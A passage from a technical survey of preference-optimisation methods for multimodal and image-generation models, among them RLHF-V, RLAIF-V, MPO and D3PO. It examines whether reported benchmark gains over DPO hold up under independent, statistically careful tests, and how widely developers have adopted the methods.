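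On Object HalBench, which checks image descriptions for objects that are not in the picture, 43.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained a hallucination before training, 44.3% after DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. Part of that improvement may come from Bunny saying less, since the share of pictured objects it mentioned on another test fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. LLaVA-1.5 showed no such fall.

Chinese groups mostly left the DPO loss unchanged or changed it little, and instead built preference pairs in which the better answer is the one that fits the image.

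### RLHF-V: people correct the errors

RLHF-V came from Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore in December 2023. Yu and colleagues argue that ranking two long descriptions is a poor way to collect preferences, because each may be right about some things and wrong about others. They asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong parts of a model's answer, then used the corrected answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They collected 1,400 pairs, with an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrections per answer. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

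Their loss, dense DPO, gives the corrected parts more weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

s(y) = (1/N) · [ Σ_unchanged log π(y_t) + γ · Σ_corrected log π(y_t) ]

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ = 5. If 8 tokens of a 64-token answer are corrections, N is 56 + 40 = 96. The corrections then carry 42% of the weight, though they make up only an eighth of the answer. TD-DPO later used the same idea for edited text, and RLHF-V is the older of the two by more than two years.

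The base model was Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model. Annotators checked its answers to 146 test questions for errors of any kind. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Training | Answers with a hallucination, of 146 |
|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 109 |
| SFT on human-labelled questions about images | 95 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 84 |
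| The same, then dense DPO on the corrections | 81 |

Half of the improvement came from SFT, and most of the rest came from ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs. The new loss accounts for three answers, too few to show that it helps. This is unsurprising because the two answers in a pair are nearly identical and DPO already concentrates on the places where they differ. The data clearly mattered more, since a model trained on only 200 corrected pairs hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 ordinary rankings from another project.

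The abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, but that figure covers objects only. The rate for errors of all kinds fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of 26%. Yu and colleagues also state that the model remained as helpful as before. Its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell by 4.4 and 6.1 points.

### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

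Human corrections are expensive, and they fit best the model whose errors people corrected. In May 2024, a group with the same lead author replaced the annotators with open models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, use ordinary DPO in four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts:

1. The latest model writes several answers to each prompt under identical settings, so that they differ in content more than in style.
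2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20."
3. A model that can see the picture answers a yes-or-no question about each claim. An answer's score is minus the number of claims it rejects.
4. Answers with different scores form preference pairs, at most two per prompt. A filter keeps chosen and rejected answers about equally long on average.

The table gives the percentage of answers with a hallucination, before and after training. The human ratings use the same 146 questions as RLHF-V.

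| Model | Method | Judge | Object HalBench | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, 13B | RLHF-V | People | 50.5, 12.2 | 74.7, 55.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 54.5, 10.5 | 67.1, 44.5 |
| OmniLMM, 12B | RLAIF-V | OmniLMM itself | 19.4, 4.5 | 52.7, 35.6 |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 13.6% and 45.9%. Every method looks better on Object HalBench than in the human ratings, because the benchmark counts only common objects and misses errors about number, position or action.

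OmniLMM's result came from a form of self-rewarding training in which the judge was a fixed copy of the model. It worked because answering a question such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" is easier than describing a whole scene correctly. When Yu and colleagues asked the LLaVA-NeXT judge for one overall grade per answer, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% of those from claim-by-claim checking. Training on the graded pairs left LLaVA-1.5 at 53.1% on Object HalBench, hardly better than no training.

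The loss is standard DPO, so the improvement came entirely from the data, and largely from using on-policy answers. With prompts from RLHF-V, LLaVA-1.5 reached 10.1% when both answers in each pair were its own, and 25.7% when human-corrected answers replaced the chosen ones. The human-corrected answers were more accurate, but the model hadn't written them, so it could distinguish them from the rejected answers by style. Step-DPO had shown a similar effect with GPT-4's corrections.

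The score counts errors but gives no credit for correct detail, so a cautious answer that mentions little can rank above a detailed one. The length filter limits this bias only on average. The method also shifts work from people to computers. For the 7B model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 chips, and training took 6 hours.

### MiniCPM-V, and the step to video

OpenBMB, an open-source project of Tsinghua researchers and the Beijing company ModelBest, almost immediately used RLAIF-V in its released MiniCPM-V models, a series of small models for phones and other devices. In *MiniCPM-V*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe RLAIF-V as the last of three training phases, after pre-training and SFT. This phase used only 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images.

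For MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, that phase lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.1% to 10.3% and raised the average over 11 general benchmarks from 64.5 to 65.1. Hallucination fell much less than it did for LLaVA-1.5, mainly because MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 hallucinated far less to begin with.

RLAIF-V was still in use a year later, alongside reinforcement learning. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) uses GRPO to train reasoning and a separate RLAIF-V stage, extended to video, to reduce hallucination. The model writes several answers about a clip, a judge checks their claims one by one, and DPO trains on pairs from images and video together. In describing this stage, the paper calls it particularly effective where factual accuracy matters but gives no separate figure for video. The developers also used the claim checker without DPO to filter long reasoning examples for SFT, which supports the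 view that the checking is the valuable part of RLAIF-V.

The MiniCPM-V developers adopted RLAIF-V, as their own reports describe. But several of them, including Tianyu Yu and Yuan Yao, invented the method, so its use there is weaker evidence of whether other developers would choose it.

### Mixed Preference Optimization

Hallucination was not the only problem. In late 2024, many open models did worse on questions about pictures when they reasoned step by step. InternVL2-8B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 58.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, when it answered directly and 56.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, blame SFT. During SFT the model always continues a correct text, whereas in use it continues its own, so small errors build up over a long solution.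 (The lead authors named Wang behind this paper, *mDPO* and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* are three different people.)

Their answer, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), adds up three losses:

L = 0.8 · L_p + 0.2 · L_q + 1 · L_g

L_p, the preference loss, is DPO's. L_q, the quality loss, comes from an earlier method called BCO and judges each answer separately:

L_q = −log σ( r_c − δ ) − log σ( −(r_r − δ) )

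Here r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and δ is a moving average of past rewards. The generation loss L_g is an SFT term equal to the negative of the chosen answer's average log-probability per token.

In the worked example for DPO, the loss was 0.313 both when the chosen answer became more likely and when both answers became less likely. If δ has settled midway between the two rewards, L_q is also the same in both cases, at 0.95, because δ moves with the rewards. Only L_g differs between the cases. For a chosen answer of 25 tokens, it is 1.88 in the first and 2.20 in the second.

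#### How the pairs are made

The dataset, MMPR, has about 3 million pairs, all built without human labels. For questions with a known answer, InternVL2 generates up to 32 solutions per question, and pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones gives 2.5 million pairs.

The other 750,000 pairs come from open questions, such as where the woman in a picture is. The model's answer when given the picture is the chosen answer. To make the rejected answer, the researchers keep the first half of the chosen one and have the model finish it without the picture. The shared first half cancels in the DPO loss, so the loss compares only the endings written with and without the picture. Training on these pairs therefore rewards attention to the image, which mDPO needed a new loss term to achieve.

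Wang and colleagues tested this method on RLAIF-V's own data by replacing only the rejected answers. InternVL2-8B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 18.4% to 7.6% with the new pairs and to 7.3% with the original pairs. Blind completion therefore worked about as well as claim checking, and on one dataset it needed 43% fewer tokens per pair.

#### What the experiments show

MPO raised InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista from 58.3% to 67.0%, close to the 67.5% that the 76-billion-parameter version scored before MPO. With MPO, the larger model reached 70.9%. The 8B model gained most on M3CoT, a test of reasoning in several subjects, where it rose from 59.3% to 79.2%. But MathVista is the fairer measure because MMPR includes training questions from M3CoT.

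To compare losses, Wang and colleagues trained the 8B model on M3CoT questions alone.

| Training | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| MPO | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Plain DPO helped a great deal, but it left the model worse at reasoning step by step than at answering directly. With large datasets it could also produce repetitive text. Adding an SFT term solved the problem, and MPO gained a further 0.2 points. With the full MMPR data, MPO beat DPO with an SFT term by 0.6 points on MathVista and by 2.3 on MathVision, a harder mathematics test, but scored 1.2 lower on M3CoT. Without any SFT term, BCO did almost as well as MPO, so keeping up the chosen answer's probability cannot fully explain the results.

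MMPR's automatically generated pairs contributed more than MPO's loss. SFT on MMPR's chosen answers raised step-by-step accuracy on MathVista from 56.8% to 64.2%, and MPO raised it to 67.0%, so imitation alone could provide nearly three quarters of the gain. On M3CoT, it could provide about half. MPO's loss is better than plain DPO for step-by-step reasoning, but its mixture of three terms has little advantage over the simpler mixture of two.

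### Who uses MPO

The laboratory's later releases kept the method. *InternVL3* (2025) compares models of seven sizes with and without MPO, using their average score on seven reasoning tests. The gain was 0.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter (1B) model, 2.9 for the 8B model, and 4.5 and 4.1 for the two largest, 38B and 78B. The 38B model gained 13.1 points on one test, which accounts for 1.9 points of its 4.5-point average gain.

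By August 2025, MPO was being used to prepare models for reinforcement learning. *InternVL3.5* (2025) runs MPO first and then GSPO, an online method related to GRPO. MPO alone raised scores on reasoning tests by up to 3.5 points and took few GPU hours. GSPO alone raised them more but took many more hours. Running MPO before GSPO gave better results than GSPO alone in half the GPU hours. This result is the best practical argument for MPO, because it holds even if reinforcement learning is the stronger method.

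Other developers took it up as well:

- Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company, used MPO after SFT in its Keye-VL models. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 580,000 preference samples, 30,000 of them ranked by people, with MMPR among the sources. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the stage two months later.
- *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for phones, borrows both MPO and MMPR for the versions that answer directly, and uses GRPO for those that reason at length.
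- NVIDIA brought MPO to the United States. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) makes it the first of five post-training stages after SFT, ahead of four rounds of reinforcement learning. Its pairs come from visual tasks, not from speech.

The open training library TRL also documents MPO as a recipe. The evidence that MPO has been adopted is strong, because it comes from the developers' own reports and covers several companies, including one outside China. The evidence for adoption of the exact loss is weaker, because NVIDIA's description mentions the preference and quality losses but not the generation loss, even though an SFT term made a large difference in the original tests.

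### D3PO and Diffusion-DPO: models that draw

D3PO, from Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen and the company Parametrix, trains models to generate pictures, whereas the methods above train models to write about them. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) published it in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* in November 2023, six months after DPO.

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, typically in 20 to 50 steps. People can judge only the finished image. DPO would treat the whole process as one answer and hold every step in memory for the update, which would take more than 100 gigabytes at about 6 gigabytes per step.

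D3PO instead treats each step as a separate decision. The state s is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action a is the slightly cleaner image that follows. For step i, the loss is

L_i = −log σ( β log( π(a_c|s_c) / π_ref(a_c|s_c) ) − β log( π(a_r|s_r) / π_ref(a_r|s_r) ) )

where c marks the path to the preferred image and r the path to the other one. The probabilities are easy to compute, because each step draws the next image from a normal distribution around the network's prediction μ, with a known spread σ_i. A step's implicit reward is therefore

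( β / 2σ_i² ) · ( ‖a − μ_ref(s)‖² − ‖a − μ(s)‖² )

It is positive if the policy's prediction lies closer to the step actually taken than the reference model's does.

The method assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the matching step towards the other image. Yang and colleagues compare this to rewarding every move in a won game. The derivation also has a gap that TDPO's derivation avoids. The published formula for the best policy omits the normalising term. That term cancels at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise, but generally not at later steps.

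D3PO nonetheless worked in the experiments. When file size or a computed beauty score determined which image was better, D3PO nearly matched methods that used the scores themselves, although it was given only which image scored higher. In another test, 16 evaluators compared two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Other raters then chose among four models' images for 300 new prompts. They chose D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, a reward-weighted method's 18.7%, the untrained model's 14.7%, and those of a model trained by SFT on the preferred images only 11%. This is the one case here in which the loss seems to have mattered more than the data, since good examples were of little use without worse ones for contrast.

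Diffusion-DPO, which researchers at Salesforce and Stanford published in the same month, solves the memory problem differently. It does not need the path by which an image came about. As *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out, it adds known noise to a finished image and measures how well the model recovers it. Up to a scaling factor, the implicit reward is

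β · ( ‖ε − ε_ref‖² − ‖ε − ε_π‖² )

where ε is the true noise and the other two symbols are the reference model's and the policy's guesses. Both methods thus reward a smaller squared error than the reference model's. Diffusion-DPO reaches its formula through several approximations, but in return it can learn from any existing collection of image pairs. D3PO requires new images with their full paths, and someone to judge them in every round.

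That difference probably decided which method spread. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) credits D3PO with avoiding the errors of a badly specified reward model, but notes that a reward model can be reused over several rounds and for new prompts, whereas D3PO needs fresh preferences. The survey also describes a later method that uses Diffusion-DPO as its baseline. No major released image generator appears to have used D3PO, so evidence of its adoption comes only from research papers.

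## Whether the reported gains survive independent tests

Most of the gains reported for Chinese variants are rises of a few benchmark points, which the method's developers measured on a handful of models against a baseline that may be poorly tuned. A rise that small may be due to chance. Developers who run their own comparison also choose the judge and the settings, and may keep adjusting the new method until it wins. SamPO's lead over DPO, for instance, nearly vanished when a rival group ran the comparison.

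Poor tuning is a particular problem with DPO. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings for one training dataset did not carry over to another. Even the loss on held-out pairs predicted benchmark scores poorly. A group that copies β and the learning rate from an earlier paper may therefore be comparing a tuned method with an untuned one.

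### Step-DPO's lead, tested

Step-DPO's reported gains over DPO are small enough that chance could matter. In the direct comparison by Lai and colleagues, Step-DPO led on MATH by 0.8 percentage points with a 7B model and 1.6 with a 72B model, or 40 and 80 of the test's 5,000 problems.

A score p on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the score and what the model would get on an endless supply of similar problems. A score of 55% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.7 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about one point.

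| Model | DPO | Step-DPO | Lead | Standard error of lead | Chance of a gap this large if the methods are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 55.0 | 55.8 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 42% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 62.5 | 64.1 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 10% |

The 7B lead is well within the noise. The 72B lead is suggestive, but it misses the usual 5% threshold.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both models answered the same problems. A paired test counts only disagreements, the problems that one model solved and the other failed, and the standard error of the lead, in problems, is roughly the square root of their number. If the two 7B models disagreed on 1,500 problems, with Step-DPO alone right on 770 and DPO alone right on 730, the lead of 40 would be about one standard error. If they disagreed on only 200, split 120 to 80, the same lead would be 2.8 standard errors and hard to attribute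 to chance. The 72B lead would pass the usual significance threshold even with 1,500 disagreements. The actual number of disagreements can't be calculated from the two percentages.

A paired test still compares only one trained model from each method. Training again with the data in a different order would produce slightly different models, and only repeated runs can show how different. If scores typically vary by 0.6 points between runs, the gap between one run of each method varies by about 0.85 points, which is as large as the 7B lead. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that variation to 0.4 points.

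There is better evidence that Step-DPO has an effect. All eight models that Lai and colleagues trained improved on MATH, by 1.0 to 3.0 points. If training had no effect, the chance of all eight improving would be 1 in 256, but this assumes independent trials, and the models share a test set and much of their training data. The gains are also measured against the starting models, so they do not show that Step-DPO is better than DPO.

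### Twenty losses, five runs each

In the controlled study *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 20 losses on preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. The study's main strength is that it repeated the training five times for each loss. All runs used the same data, optimiser and learning rate, and each loss kept its published default settings. The trained models were tested on the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set.

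Li compared plain DPO with the other 19 losses. Across 19 comparisons, at least one would be likely to pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, for each. No loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

At least two of the 20 are Chinese variants, EXO and β-DPO. A third may be Dr. DPO. Li calls it RobustDPO and describes it as distributionally robust, but cites no paper for it, and another loss has almost the same name. The table also includes the best and worst performers, neither of which is Chinese. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published means and spreads and are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

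| Loss | Mean accuracy | Spread across runs | Difference from DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| RobustDPO | 50.9 | 2.1 | +1.1 | −2.1 to 4.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| EXO | 47.5 | 2.9 | −2.2 | −6.1 to 1.6 |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | −9.3 to 1.3 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

These intervals are wide. EXO could be 6 points worse than DPO or 1.6 points better, and the study cannot tell which.

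The threshold makes this problem worse. The published spread for DPO, 2.27 points, must be the standard deviation across runs, because treating the published spreads that way in a standard test reproduces the published p-value for ORPO. If another loss varies as much as DPO, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. With so few runs, a difference has to exceed about 4.3 standard errors to pass, which is roughly 6 points. Almost none of the gains in the original papers are that large. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. With this spread the chance is about 1%, and the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for an 80% chance. The study therefore shows that none of these losses is a dramatic improvement in this setting, but it does not show that they are equal.

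The spread between runs is itself uncertain. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five original runs ended with exactly the same loss value, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in their accuracy. Li discovered that the training code had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so supposedly different runs were identical. After fixing this, Li retrained DPO and four other methods three times each, and DPO's spread was only 0.61 points. If that figure is closer to the truth, five runs were enough to detect differences of about 2 points. IPO, a loss from outside China that aims for a fixed margin, also looked better than DPO in the reruns. It scored at least 52.0% in every rerun, while DPO never got above 49.6%.

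Li's results for the Chinese losses are also open to doubt. β-DPO sets β from the average of a whole batch, but Li's batches had only eight pairs, which the program processed one at a time. If the code computed β while processing each pair, it set β separately for each one, which Wu and colleagues had found to be much worse than plain DPO. Li reports that β-DPO's training was extremely unstable. Li also describes EXO as an exponentiated-gradient method, but Ji and colleagues' loss reverses the KL divergence, so the code may not match their method.

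Results at 1.5 billion parameters do not carry over to larger models. SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at that size and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. That lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and it reversed when the grader accepted answers in any format, with SimPO falling to 81.0% and DPO rising to 85.0%. On MATH, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters, including a form of GRPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another.

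Li estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point and model size by about 50. It is believable that size matters more, since the 7B model started far ahead of the smaller ones. But the study used the same preference pairs for every loss, so it cannot test variants whose gains come from better data, such as RLAIF-V or Step-DPO.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

Using default settings may be unfair to a method that needs tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) at the company T-Tech instead tuned every loss separately in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, which they released in 2025. They gave all eight losses the same SFT model and the same pairs, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

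In the study, both tuning and the separation of training stages affected results. ASFT, one of the eight, originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.3 points. ORPO normally combines SFT and preference training in one stage, and separating them raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%.

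After tuning, the main difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Pointwise losses push each answer's score up or down separately. Two of the pointwise losses, NCA from Tsinghua and ASFT from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, are Chinese. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard and Llama 3.2 3B on 500 Reddit summaries.

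| Loss | Family | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 87.2 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses are indistinguishable, since the standard error of a single score alone is about 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise losses rank highest. There are 70 ways to choose four losses from eight, so a random ranking would produce this result 1 time in 70. The same split appeared on every measure for the 8B model and for Mistral 7B, but less clearly for the 3B model. At 8B it also held on AlpacaEval 2 when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each loss over its three best settings, so it does not depend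 on one lucky run.

NCA scored 3.9 points below DPO on Arena-Hard, a gap larger than the margins of error, which are under 2 points for each score. This fits the suspicion of NCA's developers that DPO may suit general instructions better. Their own large gains had come on reasoning tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where the pairwise losses again did as well as the pointwise ones or better. This casts doubt on NCA's advantage in mathematics, though the data and models differed from those in the original paper.

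Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that a pointwise loss uses part of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which does not change their order. A pairwise loss does not train the model to do this. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss works well, so the difference should appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The pattern in the results fits this hypothesis.

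The title overstates the similarity, since the best and worst losses are 8 points apart on Arena-Hard. The results still undermine claims that a new loss beats DPO. SimPO and ORPO score higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, but their margins of error overlap with DPO's.

### The survey's benchmark table

The 2025 survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues compares nine preference losses on four models. Only one of the nine, RRHF, is Chinese. For the two base models, the researchers first ran SFT and then trained on existing UltraFeedback pairs. For the two Instruct models, which were already trained for chat, they made new pairs from the models' own answers. The scores below are averages over six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

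| Starting model | Before | RRHF | DPO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 25.4 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 31.6 (ORPO) |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 31.9 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 35.1 (SLiC-HF) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.9 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 34.2 (DPO and R-DPO) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 38.7 (RRHF) |

RRHF comes first on one model, by 0.1 points, and does no better than SFT on the other three. On Mistral-7B-Base, its MATH score fell from 9.2% to 1.7%. Preference training barely helped the Instruct models. All nine losses made Mistral-7B-Instruct worse, and only RRHF improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

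The table has no margins of error, and several of its tests are small. On GPQA, a set of about 450 science questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 30% is 3 points, more than most of the gaps between methods. ORPO's large lead on Mistral-7B-Base comes mostly from one test of how well models follow precise instructions. Three other losses have higher averages than ORPO on Llama-3-8B-Base, although the survey describes ORPO as having the highest average on both base models.

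These tests also don't directly measure what the training data rewards. UltraFeedback pairs train a model to give better chat answers, which a loss could do well without improving the model's science or mathematics. The table is good evidence that the choice of loss has little consistent effect on general ability, but weak evidence about its effect on chat answers.

### Tsinghua's challenge to DPO

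In April 2024, a Chinese group questioned whether DPO was the right method to modify at all. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, noted that DPO did best on academic benchmarks while successful products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. The work was led from Tsinghua. (Its first author is not the Xu of Full-Step-DPO.)

Their theoretical argument is that the DPO loss lets a model favour answers outside the training data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities of the first and second answers, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum whenever b = 0. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the unseen third answer 0.9 therefore minimises the DPO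 loss. PPO could not produce this policy, because its KL penalty rules out any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability.

Xu, Fu and colleagues conclude that PPO's possible solutions are a strict subset of DPO's. Their argument for strictness relies on an example in which a third answer, outside the preference pair, starts with zero probability, but a language model gives every text some probability. If the third answer starts with even a tiny probability, some reward function fits the pair perfectly and makes the same bad policy optimal for PPO. In practice, the methods differ because PPO samples new answers during training and penalises drift on them, while DPO controls only the answers in its pairs. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept such answers improbable.

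The dialogue experiments, which used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's HH data, also test RRHF and PRO independently. A reward model that none of the methods had used in training scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the SFT model's answers.

| Method | Reward | Wins, ties and losses against SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29, 37, 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34, 33, 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 |
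| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54, 33, 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 |

Neither RRHF nor PRO improved on SFT in this test. The RRHF paper had reported that RRHF matched PPO, and the PRO paper had reported that PRO beat DPO when each prompt had two answers, but neither result held.

Much of DPO's weakness on safety came from its training data. DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained only on general instructions. Extra SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but PPO's answers were much more helpful. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* connects DPO's sensitivity to SFT with the theoretical result that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that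 of chosen ones.

The largest gaps were in programming. The table gives results for CodeLlama-34B. On APPS, the score is the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved. On CodeContests, a harder set, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

| Method | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not reported | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.2 |
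| PPO | 44.4 | 22.4 |

After DPO, the model often wrote meaningless code. A score of zero suggests that training collapsed more than that the method is modestly weaker, and the data may have contributed. On CodeContests, DPO learned from programs in the dataset, while PPO learned from programs the model wrote itself. On APPS, when all five of the model's attempts at a training problem were wrong, iterative DPO used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. The model could then tell chosen answers from rejected ones by style. The same problem weakened Step-DPO and RLAIF-V when the chosen answers didn't come from the model being trained.

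PPO also needed careful tuning to beat DPO. With a batch size of 64 and ordinary settings, it scored 18.0% on APPS, far below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised that to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model towards the policy to 44.4%. A comparison made before those changes would have favoured DPO, which may be why PPO had looked weak in earlier academic work.

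### What later work found about DPO and PPO

Later studies mostly support the claim that training on fresh answers beats training on a fixed set. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several papers that reach this conclusion, but argues that offline methods still deserve study. In Li's reruns at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. On MATH, GRPO and DPO were nearly equal, at 26.6% and 26.5%. A year earlier, the iterative DPO of Tu and colleagues, which learned only from the model's own solutions, had roughly matched reinforcement learning on average in mathematics. The failure on code is therefore not a general limit of the DPO loss.

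Part of the advantage may come from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* identifies the separate preference model as a key reason iterative methods beat offline DPO. Its method, DP3O, first trains such a model, then trains the policy on the probability the model assigns to each preference, without collecting new answers. A probability such as 60% carries more information than a bare label, and the paper proves a tighter bound on error on new data for DP3O than for DPO with ordinary labels.

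On the theoretical side, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. However, DPO can compute its loss exactly from the data, whereas PPO and GRPO use noisy estimates from samples. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025), Su, Zhu and colleagues, a group led from Beijing Jiaotong University, order these methods by how much information about the reward they need. PPO needs the reward's value for each answer, while DPO needs only to know which of two answers won. They also argue that DPO converges to a different policy from the one its original derivation describes.

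## Which variants changed how models are trained

Independent tests measure how well a variant works, but not whether developers use it. A variant can outperform others in a fair comparison and never be used outside the paper that introduced it. Developers may also adopt a variant with a small advantage because it takes little compute or because their software already includes it.

### Signs of changed practice

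From weakest to strongest, these are the observable signs that a variant has changed practice:

- Citation. This is weak evidence, because a paper may cite a method only to list it or to beat it in a comparison.
- Inclusion in training software. Anyone who uses the software can then try the method by changing a setting, but perhaps nobody does.
- Use by another group, for its own purposes and not just as a baseline.
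- Use in a released model.
- Continued use a year later, when the developer has had time to try alternatives.

Use by a method's own inventors counts for less, since they have other reasons to choose it.

Few new methods are even added to training software. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced reinforcement learning methods through seven open training frameworks. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general method between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 had their method added to any of the seven. Those 37 do not include DPO losses, but the pattern probably applies to them too. Among the papers from 2025, 29% of the included methods changed only a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in an existing loss, compared with 9% of a sample of the others. Both groups were equally likely to have released code, at 44%.

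If a technical report doesn't mention a method, the developers may still have used it. Pan also read the reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, looking for 13 reinforcement learning methods that several frameworks include. Only six reports state that the developers used any of them. Three describe a variant of one under a name the developer chose, so a search for the usual name would miss it. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss gives no detail about the algorithm.

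If developers who use a method mention it half the time, and you start out 50% sure that a developer uses it, finding no mention should lower that only to 33%. The better reason to doubt that a developer secretly uses a particular DPO variant is that there are dozens of them and a developer needs at most one. If a report lists its training stages in order and the variant isn't among them, that is stronger evidence that it wasn't used, though the report may still omit a stage.

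### Chinese developers' reports from 2024 and 2025

Chinese developers used DPO widely in this period, but in its standard form or with their own changes rather than with the losses Chinese universities were publishing.

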